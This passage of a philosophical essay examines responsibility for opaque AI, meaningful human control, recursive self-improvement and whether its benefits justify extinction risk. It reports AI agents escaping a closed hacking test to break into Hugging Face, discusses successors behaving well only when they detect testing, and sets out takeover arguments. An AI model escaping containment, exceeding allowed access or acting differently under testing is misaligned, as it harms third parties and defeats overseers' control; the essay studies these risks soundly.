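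A better argument concerns the decision-maker's duties rather than what the patient is told. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that people who make decisions about others owe them duties of consideration, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties. If a bank can't tell whether its system took account of the relevant facts about an applicant, it can't tell whether it has considered her properly. This isn't a double standard, because a loan officer who judged her by her clothes would violate the same duty. But the argument doesn't make it wrong to use the diagnostic tool, because the doctor can still order another test, ask the patient what she wants, and take account of things the tool never had as input.

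### Who answers for the harm

Matthias argues that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and have a real choice. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the results if it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias uses the term *responsibility gap* for cases like this, in which nobody has enough control to take responsibility. He thought the gap would widen as programmers gave up more control, eventually reaching programs that evolve other programs, where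 the designer "creates a machine that programs itself".

Matthias thought it was unrealistic to give up such machines, and he did not conclude that people should stop building them. But the difficulty of giving them up doesn't justify building them. The responsibility gap shows that building them is wrong only if we add a further premise, such as that it is wrong to expose people to serious harm that nobody will have to answer for.

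The premise is plausible, but somebody is still responsible in the hospital case. We blame a drunk driver for a crash even if he was in no state to avoid it, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use this example to show how responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. The hospital chose to use the tool knowing that it would alarm about one in twenty healthy patients, even though nobody could foresee which ones. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add that doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners, whose workings they cannot fully explain.

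Matthias foresaw the appeal to error rates and rejected it. He argues that even if 97 percent of lifts run almost perfectly, errors can still happen, so the figure doesn't settle who is responsible for them. That is true, but sometimes nobody is responsible. He gives the example of a Mars rover, steered from Earth, that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. No one is at fault, and society bears the cost. A false alarm may be bad luck of the same kind if the hospital tested its tool properly, told patients about the risk and had no better option, but we can blame the hospital if it skipped the tests.

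Philosophers still disagree about how much of the gap such replies close. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes fatalists, who think nothing can close it, from deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle it, and describes several proposals in between. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers AI agents that act with no human operator. Where such an agent could do significant harm, the paper recommends finding ways to hold accountable either the agent itself or something associated with it, such as its owner.

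Finding an owner would help, but it is less clear what holding an AI accountable would achieve. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that AI systems have no concept of punishment and cannot learn from sanctions, and that better engineering won't change this. That seems too strong, since training already uses scores to change a model's behaviour. But retraining a system or switching it off only prevents a repeat, and the victims may still want someone to answer for what happened.

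### Approval without understanding

*No One to Blame* also describes *nominal responsibility*, in which someone is responsible on paper but lacks the authority to intervene. Even a person with full authority to refuse may not know when to use it. Matthias considered having an expert confirm each of the cancer tool's diagnoses, but noted that this would defeat the purpose of a tool for places with no experts. In a later chapter, *From coder to creator* (2009), he argued more generally that people cannot supervise some machines because those machines have better sensors, faster processing and perfect memory. People who sign off anyway may be doing no more than pressing a button whenever a light comes on, an example Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give of a human who is present but not in control.

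A person can have good reason to approve a result without understanding how the system reached it. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that much of medicine already works this way. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without knowing for certain why it works. Some treatments with convincing explanations, however, have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing more breast tissue should make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, and more of them developed cancer than in the control group. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing matters more than explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice".

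Durán and Jongsma defend a theory of when to trust an algorithm, called *computational reliabilism*. On this view, doctors are justified in believing an algorithm's results if it is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. There are four signs of reliability:

- Its developers have checked its results against known solutions and experimental data.
- The results reflect the core features of the model and are not artefacts of some simplification in it.
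- The methods behind it have a history of successes and failures from which people can learn.
- Experts in the field have evaluated it.

They add that reliable results don't settle what to do. If an algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both may be putting safety first. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) finds some of this argument compelling but still sees reasons for fear, including that being justified in believing a prediction doesn't by itself justify acting on it.

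The hospital can deal with the gap because it knows the error rates. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, the tool would miss one cancer and alarm 45 healthy people, while the doctors would miss four and alarm 27. So the hospital has to decide whether catching three more cancers is worth 18 more false alarms. People can make that judgment and defend it to patients without knowing how the tool works, so their approval is still meaningful. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman similarly concludes that there is a compelling case against using black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that nobody can explain.

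### From a diagnosis to a successor

A company would face a different decision from the hospital's if an opaque AI system designed its own successor and the company had to choose whether to build it. The AI system may be no more opaque than the hospital's tool, but the company can learn much less from its track record.

London acknowledges limits to his argument and wants regulators to restrict each system to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate. For example, a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was correct because hospitals normally sent these patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care could have killed them. If a system designs a successor, the successor will do many things that nobody has tested. A laboratory's next drug must go through trials even if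 its last one worked, and London notes that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

The company will also have far fewer results to judge by. If the tool makes no serious error on 3,000 slides, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate of serious error is below about 0.1 percent. If a system has designed five successors and all five have turned out well, the same calculation shows only that its failure rate is below about 45 percent. (After *n* successes and no failures, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).) Even that weak bound assumes that the cases are alike. This is roughly true of slides from one hospital, but each successor is designed to differ from the last.

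Durán and Jongsma could answer that the company should trust the process rather than each product. That might work if one fixed system designed a long series of models. But in recursive self-improvement (RSI), the designer changes with each generation, and each new designer has no track record. The other signs of reliability also become harder to find. If a design is better than any human's, there may be no known solutions to compare it with, and the experts who should evaluate it would be judging work beyond their own abilities.

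Mistakes in self-improving AI are also harder to undo than mistakes in a medical tool. A false alarm from the tool harms one patient, further tests will usually expose it, and the hospital can stop using the tool. A flaw in an AI's successor may go unnoticed, pass to later generations, and be discovered only when nobody can correct it. If each generation had a 1 percent chance of introducing such a flaw, the chance of at least one in 50 generations would be about 40 percent. Later systems might repair earlier flaws, so the risk need not accumulate this way, but we can't count on a system with the wrong aims to repair them.

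The company could have another AI system check the design. Durán and Jongsma describe a regress that arises when engineers try to explain an opaque algorithm with a second program that shows which features the algorithm relied on. People then need grounds for trusting the second program, which may be just as opaque. An AI reviewer raises the same problem, because people can test it only on flaws they know how to recognise.

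Conitzer makes the related point that if people fully automate alignment research, building the automated researcher will be the last alignment work they do. He doubts that they can do it well without a clearer idea of what might go wrong. If a company is going to start recursive self-improvement anyway, he thinks an automated researcher would be better than nothing, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

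The reply that this objection applies a double standard is partly right. Human researchers can't fully explain where their ideas come from, and the models they design are already opaque, so it would be odd to object to an AI designer merely because it can't account for its ideas. But treating people and machines alike would also require safeguards for AI similar to those we have for people. We put up with the opacity of human minds partly because we limit what any one person can do and can dismiss people who do badly. No sensible company would let an executive whose reasoning nobody could follow choose her own replacement, give that replacement greater powers, and let the replacement do the same in turn.

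### Could people keep control?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote mainly about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, but they intended their account of *meaningful human control* to apply more widely. It doesn't require a person to approve each action. It sets two necessary conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system demonstrably and verifiably responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, however many layers of software lie between people and the outcome.
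- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it is capable of and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold that person to account for them.

Tracking has to hold in situations that haven't come up yet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on its photographs but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracing requires the same person to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody then meets the condition, even though the organisation has all the necessary knowledge.

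Neither condition requires anyone to explain the system's inner workings, so an opaque system can still be under human control. A doctor satisfies tracing by knowing the cancer tool's error rates and which kinds of patient the hospital tested it on, and by expecting to answer for using it. The tool satisfies tracking, within its narrow job, if it responds to cancer and not to, say, the marks a particular laboratory leaves on its slides.

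Both conditions would be much harder to meet under full RSI, with no people in the loop. Tracking is possible in principle, because if alignment succeeded at every generation, later systems would respond to human reasons even without supervision. But someone would have to verify this, and the snow problem would be worse here, because a successor might behave well in tests only because it could tell it was being tested.

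The people who start the process can accept the blame for whatever follows, as we blame a drunk driver for choosing to drink. But accepting blame doesn't give them control, because they may have no idea what the twentieth successor will be able to do. If AI reached Conitzer's third level, where people can't grasp what it is doing, nobody could meet the tracing condition.

A company might try to limit the effects instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can keep a self-driving car under control by changing the road, for example by giving it a separate lane away from cyclists and pedestrians. Similarly, a company could run the loop on isolated machines with a fixed amount of compute. Someone might then understand the worst it could do without understanding how it worked. But the barriers would have to hold against systems more capable than the barriers' designers, and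 they would stop protecting anyone once the company released the result.

The company could also pause after each generation until at least one person with the authority to refuse understood what the new system could do. That would no longer be full recursive self-improvement, and the pauses would probably be longest for the most capable systems, which a company in a hurry would most want to use.

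## Could the benefits justify the risk?

Pausing after each generation of AI delays the company, and people may die as a result, because a self-improving system might have found a cure for their disease sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day against the danger of building superintelligence. The argument for building quickly rests mostly on preventing such deaths, and the argument against it is that the system might kill everyone.

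### What a delay costs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease for which researchers found a cure a few years later. If the research had gone slightly faster, his father might have lived. People who want to build quickly think every year of delay will cause millions of deaths like his.

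An estimate of the benefits should include only what self-improving AI would add to what people would get without it. In *Stop!*, a plea to AI researchers, the technology investor Geoff Ralston (2026) argues that specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can save lives without recursive self-improvement (RSI) or superintelligence. That is true of some diseases. But most deaths in rich countries are from conditions that come with age, and nobody knows whether specialised systems would be enough to deal with ageing itself.

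Some people expect benefits far larger than cures. Bostrom (2003, *Astronomical Waste*) estimated how many people could live around other stars if humanity had the technology to reach them. Even on his most cautious assumptions, each second of delay in reaching them loses more than ten trillion possible lives. This looks like an overwhelming argument for haste, at least for utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible.

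Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a one-year delay loses less than a billionth of what humanity could achieve, while extinction loses all of it. By his reckoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He added that this changes on a *person-affecting* view, which counts only what happens to people who exist now or will exist anyway. Those people can't wait ten million years, so anyone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of them dying of old age against the risk of AI killing them. The best reason for haste is therefore that living people don't want to die, since the much larger long-term benefits favor caution.

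### The argument for catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the best-known defenders of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

1. Companies grow AI systems by training them and do not write the systems' goals. A system that training has made very good at hard tasks will act as though it wants things.
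2. It will not want quite what its makers trained it to want. Natural selection gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, and humans went on to invent sucralose, which is sweet and has almost no energy in it.
3. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials and with nobody interfering. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to take what humans need to live, even if it bore them no ill will.
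4. Humans would lose the conflict. We can't predict how it would win, just as we can't predict a chess program's moves, but we can predict who wins.
5. Engineers normally learn from their failures. Here the methods must work on the first system strong enough to win, though people can test them only on weaker ones.
6. So if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone dies.

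Much of this is plausible, but the conclusion is close to certain only if every step is. Someone who thinks each of the first five steps is 80 percent likely, given the ones before, should put the chance that the whole argument works at about one in three. Step 2 seems the most open to doubt. Selection also gave humans a strong concern for their children, and most parents still have it. An AI that cared about people even a little might spare them, since that would take very little of its resources. Bostrom similarly says in his 2026 paper that it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill every human. But one in three is still an enormous risk, and a catastrophe could also happen in a way the argument leaves out.

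Some evidence now exists about how capable systems behave when nobody is steering them. According to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had escaped from a closed environment where it was testing their hacking skills and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to help them achieve the test's goal.

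This resembles the boat that kept circling for points, except that the agents could act outside their environment. It supports step 2, since they pursued a score in ways OpenAI did not intend. It is weak evidence for step 4, because people found out and the damage was small. Amodei thinks the small damage should not reassure anyone, because a group of more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic harm, and within six to twelve months might be able to take over the internet. That is a forecast, but companies are certainly trying to build more capable agents.

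Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, recently joined OpenAI's board. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development went as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview a few days later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

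Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems making the decisions that matter on Earth, with nobody able to stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but that is not the same as extinction, so his estimate of even odds can't be used directly as the probability that everyone dies.

Some of the people building these systems have similar fears. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger knows the systems better than most critics. But people who already worried about AI were especially likely to take jobs like his, so we can't treat safety researchers as a fair sample of expert opinion.

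### How much safety must a year buy?

Suppose a company could launch superintelligence today. With probability *P* it kills everyone, and otherwise it ends all death at once. Nobody expects anything so good, but the assumption makes delay as expensive as it could possibly be. About 60 million people die each year out of 8.2 billion, or 0.73 percent. If the company waits a year, it loses those people. In return, safety research lowers the risk by some amount, Δ. More of the people now alive survive if the company waits, provided that

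Δ > 0.73% × (1 − *P*), approximately.

If the risk of extinction is small, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses when it cuts that risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. If the risk is 50 percent, a cut of about 0.4 points is enough, because those who die waiting would have had a 50 percent chance of dying in the launch anyway. It is fair to count each death equally here, even though the people who die in any given year are mostly old, because if AI would have ended death, a ninety-year-old loses as much future as a child.

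Suppose the risk is 20 percent and each year the company waits, research removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. The first year removes two percentage points, more than three times what is needed to justify the delay. Later years remove less, and after about eleven years, when the risk is down to about 6 percent, further delay isn't justified. So even someone who is willing to wait but cares only about people now alive would eventually launch at a risk that most of us would find horrifying. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the first year removes only half a point, and by the same reasoning the company should launch at once. If the whole risk is below 0.7 percent, a year's delay loses more lives than it saves, even if it makes the system perfectly safe.

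The smaller AI's benefits would be, the less a year's delay has to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. If AI prevented half of all deaths, a reduction of only about 0.37 percentage points would be enough. If it prevented those deaths without stopping ageing, the people it saved might gain ten years each, whereas extinction would take an average of about 40 years from everyone. A reduction of about 0.09 points would then justify the delay.

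The reduction in AI risk needed to justify a delay is much smaller if future generations count. On the figures in Bostrom's 2003 paper, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. That calculation ignores other dangers. A war or an engineered disease might destroy humanity during the delay, and a well-behaved superintelligence might have prevented it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI and finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent. If the other dangers came to 0.1 percent a year and AI would remove them, each year of waiting would have to cut the AI risk by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which is less than 0.7 but not negligible.

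### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom argues in his 2026 paper that building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. The patient may die during the operation, but the disease will kill him without it, so he has no safe choice. He also has to decide when to have the surgery, since a better surgeon may become available if he lives long enough.

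Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they would live about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

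It would be a mistake to treat the 97 percent figure as a recommendation, because it is based on average years of life, as if a life 35 times as long were 35 times as good. Bostrom himself notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The average is also the same whether there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies or a certainty that 97 percent of people die while the rest live for centuries.

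The choice between now and never is also unrealistic, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait if safety research steadily lowers the risk. These are some of the best delays given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
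| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If it progresses quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it progresses very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worth the deaths that occur in the meantime.

Many of the delays are short partly because Bostrom simplifies the death rate. To give people an average of 40 more years, he assumes that 2.5 percent of them die every year. The real figure is about 0.75 percent, because most people now alive will die decades from now. Over a short delay, the model therefore counts more than three times as many deaths as would occur. If the risk is 20 percent and research removes a tenth of it each year, using the real death rate in Bostrom's own formula gives a delay of about eleven years instead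 of eight months. (The right answer is slightly lower, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.) The change matters less when research is fast. If research removes half the risk each year, the best delay goes from 2.6 years to about 4.4.

Bostrom makes a better case about when to pause. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it in their research, so he expects safety to improve very quickly for some weeks or months and then more slowly. In most of his examples, it is best to reach the capability quickly and then wait a few months to a few years before deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of the models of that time was like studying human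 psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

This advice assumes that the danger begins when the company deploys the system, but a self-improving system does its most important work inside the company, before any customer has used it. Even before deployment, the system may already be designing its successor. Christiano also doubts that a company could hold such a system back for long, because someone might steal it or it might leak. So the company might have to pause before it has the system, when a pause would be less useful.

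The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds, so on Bostrom's reasoning that person should usually want an earlier launch than someone young and comfortable. Whether people who want an earlier launch may impose the gamble on those who don't is a separate question. People's actual opinions don't follow the theory closely. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician aged 58, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent, and in *Full speed ahead* he treats the race to superintelligence as a threat to his chances of reaching 65.

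Bostrom denies that his models support any particular policy. For example, a badly designed pause could push the work into secret military projects or become a permanent ban. He also says that a full answer would have to consider humanity's long-term survival, which this paper leaves out. His earlier paper suggests how much difference including it could make.

### Growth against extinction

People hope for more from AI than longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking to become richer. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in recent American history, and that each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. He says he made up the risk figure. In his model, society chooses how long to use the AI before switching it off.

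It should carry on as long as

annual risk × value of a year of life < annual growth,

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000, so its value is about six. At first, then, the cost is 1% × 6 = 6 percent of consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so society uses the AI. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

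How long this takes depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Under *log utility*, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the value of a year of life rises with the logarithm of consumption. For it to rise from six to ten, consumption must grow by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at a risk of 1 percent a year is *e*^(−0.4), or about 67 percent. So society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If the annual risk were 2 percent, the expected loss would be 12 percent of consumption from the start, and society should never use the AI.

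Economists often assume more *risk aversion* than log utility implies. They measure it with a number, γ, which is 1 for log utility. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, however rich people become. With γ at 2 and the annual risk back at 1 percent, society should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57 percent richer and have accepted a total risk of 4 percent. With γ at 3, it should accept a total risk of about 2 percent.

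In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Jones works out the highest risk worth taking for several possible rewards:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Fairly cautious people would accept hardly more risk for unlimited wealth than for fast growth, because their well-being is already near the most that income can provide. They would accept far more risk for a longer life. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra income does. If Jones is right, a company that wants to justify a large risk of extinction needs to show that its AI would help people live longer, not just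 make them richer.

When Jones gives future generations more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings unlimited consumption without lengthening lives, but rises above 90 percent if AI also halves the death rate. The second result seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 paper, in which the future was a reason for caution. It arises because Jones's society must take the AI now or never have it, so refusing it would deny every later generation the longer lives as well. If society could wait, later generations would get those lives from a safer system, and their interests would again favour caution. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the option of delaying while safety research lowers the risk.

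He also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse because it also ends everything that people hoped would outlast them. If they are right, all the figures in the table are too high.

### If AI is a normal technology

All these arguments assume that AI may soon be powerful enough to end most disease or to end humanity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject both pictures. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.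 They expect the effects of AI to spread over decades, because people and institutions have to change before they can make much use of a new technology.

If they are right, a year's delay in AI would lead to fewer deaths than Amodei fears, because new drugs would still have to go through trials and hospitals would have to adopt them. The delay would also prevent less harm, because people would have time to notice and correct faults even without it.

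Narayanan has since applied this view to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now does. He argues that handing tasks to AI is a long way from automating a whole process, and further still from an intelligence explosion. AI already writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they still need their engineers and release products only moderately faster. He expects research to go the same way, with people doing whatever is too hard to specify as a task. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled is compatible with people remaining the bottleneck, but it suggests that they limit progress less than one might have guessed from the software companies.

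Narayanan thinks this bottleneck also keeps people in control, except under full RSI, which would remove it. He considers that kind of closed loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of compute a company uses. Narayanan, a leading sceptic about superintelligence, therefore agrees with Ralston about which process is dangerous, although they disagree about how close anyone is to it. A company could give up the closed loop and keep most of the benefits Narayanan expects from AI, since he thinks they depend on people.

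### When the probabilities differ a hundredfold

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on risks to humanity. Its superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, gave a median estimate of 0.38 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. These estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and a calculation that weighs the benefits against the risk can't be much more reliable than the estimates it uses.

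Part of the gap exists because people were answering different questions. The superforecasters had to allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence this century, and they answered before ChatGPT came out. Christiano's estimate was for a takeover within three years if nobody slows down. But people who answer the same question still disagree widely. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that such figures are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate, and no accepted theory predicts one, so in their view the estimates are only feelings expressed as numbers.

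The risk estimates aren't measurements, but a government still has to decide whether to let the work continue. If it ignores every estimate and allows the work, it is acting as though the risk were low enough. It can at least check how much its decision depends on whose estimate it accepts.

Suppose one expert tells a minister that launching superintelligence now carries a 50 percent risk of extinction, and another says 0.5 percent. Both agree that a year of research would remove a tenth of the risk, which is five percentage points if the first expert is right and 0.05 if the second is. The minister doesn't know how to settle the disagreement. Assume again that AI would end all death and that only people now alive count. Waiting is then the better choice if she thinks the first expert has more than about a 13 percent chance of being right, so she can have good reason to wait even if she believes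 the second is probably right.

A pessimist has to be credible to win this argument, though not more credible than the optimist. Naming a frightening number is not enough, because a view to which the minister gives a 1 percent chance would add only 0.05 points to what she expects a year's delay to achieve, far less than the 0.7 or so that she needs.

The experts' agreement about the value of a year is the least realistic part of the example. Forecasters have published many estimates of the total risk but very few of how much a year's research would reduce it, and the decision to wait depends at least as much on that reduction. Amodei thinks it would be large. Christiano told Patel that no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find a solution themselves. Waiting a year may achieve little if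 the systems can find one only after they have become dangerous, or if a rival keeps building. Companies could improve on these guesses by stating, before a pause, what they expect to learn and what result would persuade them to wait longer.

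## Who may take this risk on everyone's behalf?

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. But a surgeon who thinks an operation is worth the risk still needs the patient's consent. So even if the benefits of self-improving AI outweigh the risk, it doesn't follow that a company may build it. The company would be gambling with the lives of about eight billion people, hardly any of whom have agreed.

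### Putting other people at risk

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of a harm must be before imposing it on someone stops violating their rights. Both simple answers fail. If imposing any risk without consent violates rights, nobody may drive, because every driver slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die. But if imposing a risk never violates rights, people may do anything to each other as long as the odds are good. A cut-off, such as one in a million, looks arbitrary. Nozick pointed out that people who believe in rights think even stealing a penny is wrong, so they have no obvious place to draw a line.

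Risk analysts usually avoid the problem by adding up everyone's risks and benefits and allowing the risk if the benefits are greater. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives a case where this seems wrong. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman can stop the leak, but he would have a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. Otherwise the factory must release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Sending him in means 0.9 expected deaths instead of ten, but Hansson thinks a rational person might still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him.

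Adding up also works best for risks that people run many times. If experts expect a seat-belt law to save 100 lives a year, it will probably save about 100. Extinction can happen only once, so good luck elsewhere can't make up for it.

Hansson instead starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what could override it. A benefit to somebody else isn't enough, since a factory could then poison its neighbours for its customers' sake. But requiring each risky act to benefit the person at risk would stop all traffic, because a stranger's driving does nothing for me. I do benefit, though, from a system in which we each accept the risk of the other's driving. Hansson adds that the system must be fair, to rule out a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be on its own. He concludes that we may put someone at risk only within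 an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that leaves that person better off.

Driving roughly meets this standard. Most people drive or use goods that drivers deliver, insurers compensate victims, and a town can close its streets to cars. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is much harder to justify this way. A handful of companies impose the risk, and nobody else can impose a similar one in return or move out of range. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

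Nobody has guaranteed that the benefits will reach everyone. A farmer in a country with few hospitals would run the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in an AI company, but might wait decades for any new medicines. Governments could tax the gains and share them, but they couldn't compensate anyone for extinction.

Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and a lot depends on what "equitable" means. If AI cured most diseases everywhere, its makers could argue that the bargain had been fair. But they would have to make that argument to each person at risk, and a large total benefit would not be enough.

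### Before or after the risk falls

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle permitting it, and that we must justify risks to each person separately. They disagree about when to consider people's complaints. Johann Frick argues in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that we should consider them *ex ante*, before anyone knows who will suffer.

Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a permanent limp. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of complete protection and otherwise fails, so about 1,000 will die. Beforehand, the second vaccine is the better bet for every child, so Frick thinks we may choose it. Philosophers who judge *ex post*, by how things turn out, reply that we know some children will die, and that those children will have a far more serious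 complaint than children left with a limp. They add that it shouldn't matter that we don't know their names. But this reasoning might also rule out driving, since we know that some pedestrians will be killed.

For extinction, the disagreement matters less. In the vaccine case, each child has a 0.1 percent chance of dying, but it is almost certain that some child will. Suppose instead that all the vaccine comes from one batch, which has a 0.1 percent chance of being useless. Each child's chance of dying is the same as before, but the chance that at least one child dies is now 0.1 percent too. The risk of extinction is like the risk of a bad batch, because either everyone dies or no one does. If we weight complaints by their probability, it makes no difference whether we use the chance that a particular person dies or the chance that somebody does.

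Contractualists compare people's claims one at a time rather than adding them together, so we still have to decide whose claim is strongest. Suppose launching a self-improving AI today carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, waiting ten years would remove the risk, and the AI would add 40 years to everyone's life. A 20-year-old with 60 years ahead of her can expect 100 years if the company waits and 80 if it launches, so she loses 20 years if it launches. A patient with one year to live can expect one year if the company waits and about 33 if it launches, so he gains about 32. His claim is stronger than hers, and would still be stronger if a billion people were in her position. (If the AI added only ten years, her claim would be stronger.) I doubt many people would accept that one patient's illness could justify a gamble with everyone's life, so comparing claims one at a time is probably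 not enough for risks of this kind.

Frick adds the requirement that each stage of a process be justifiable to everyone at the time it happens. Judging risks only beforehand seems to permit a lottery that picks a few people for lethal medical experiments, provided the research raises everyone's life expectancy. Frick's requirement rules this out because, once the lottery has picked someone, the doctors can no longer justify the experiment to him. By the same reasoning, a company that had justified building the first generation of a self-improving system would have to justify the twentieth separately, using whatever people had learned by then. Nobody can do this if no people are involved between generations.

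### Jonas and the survival of humanity

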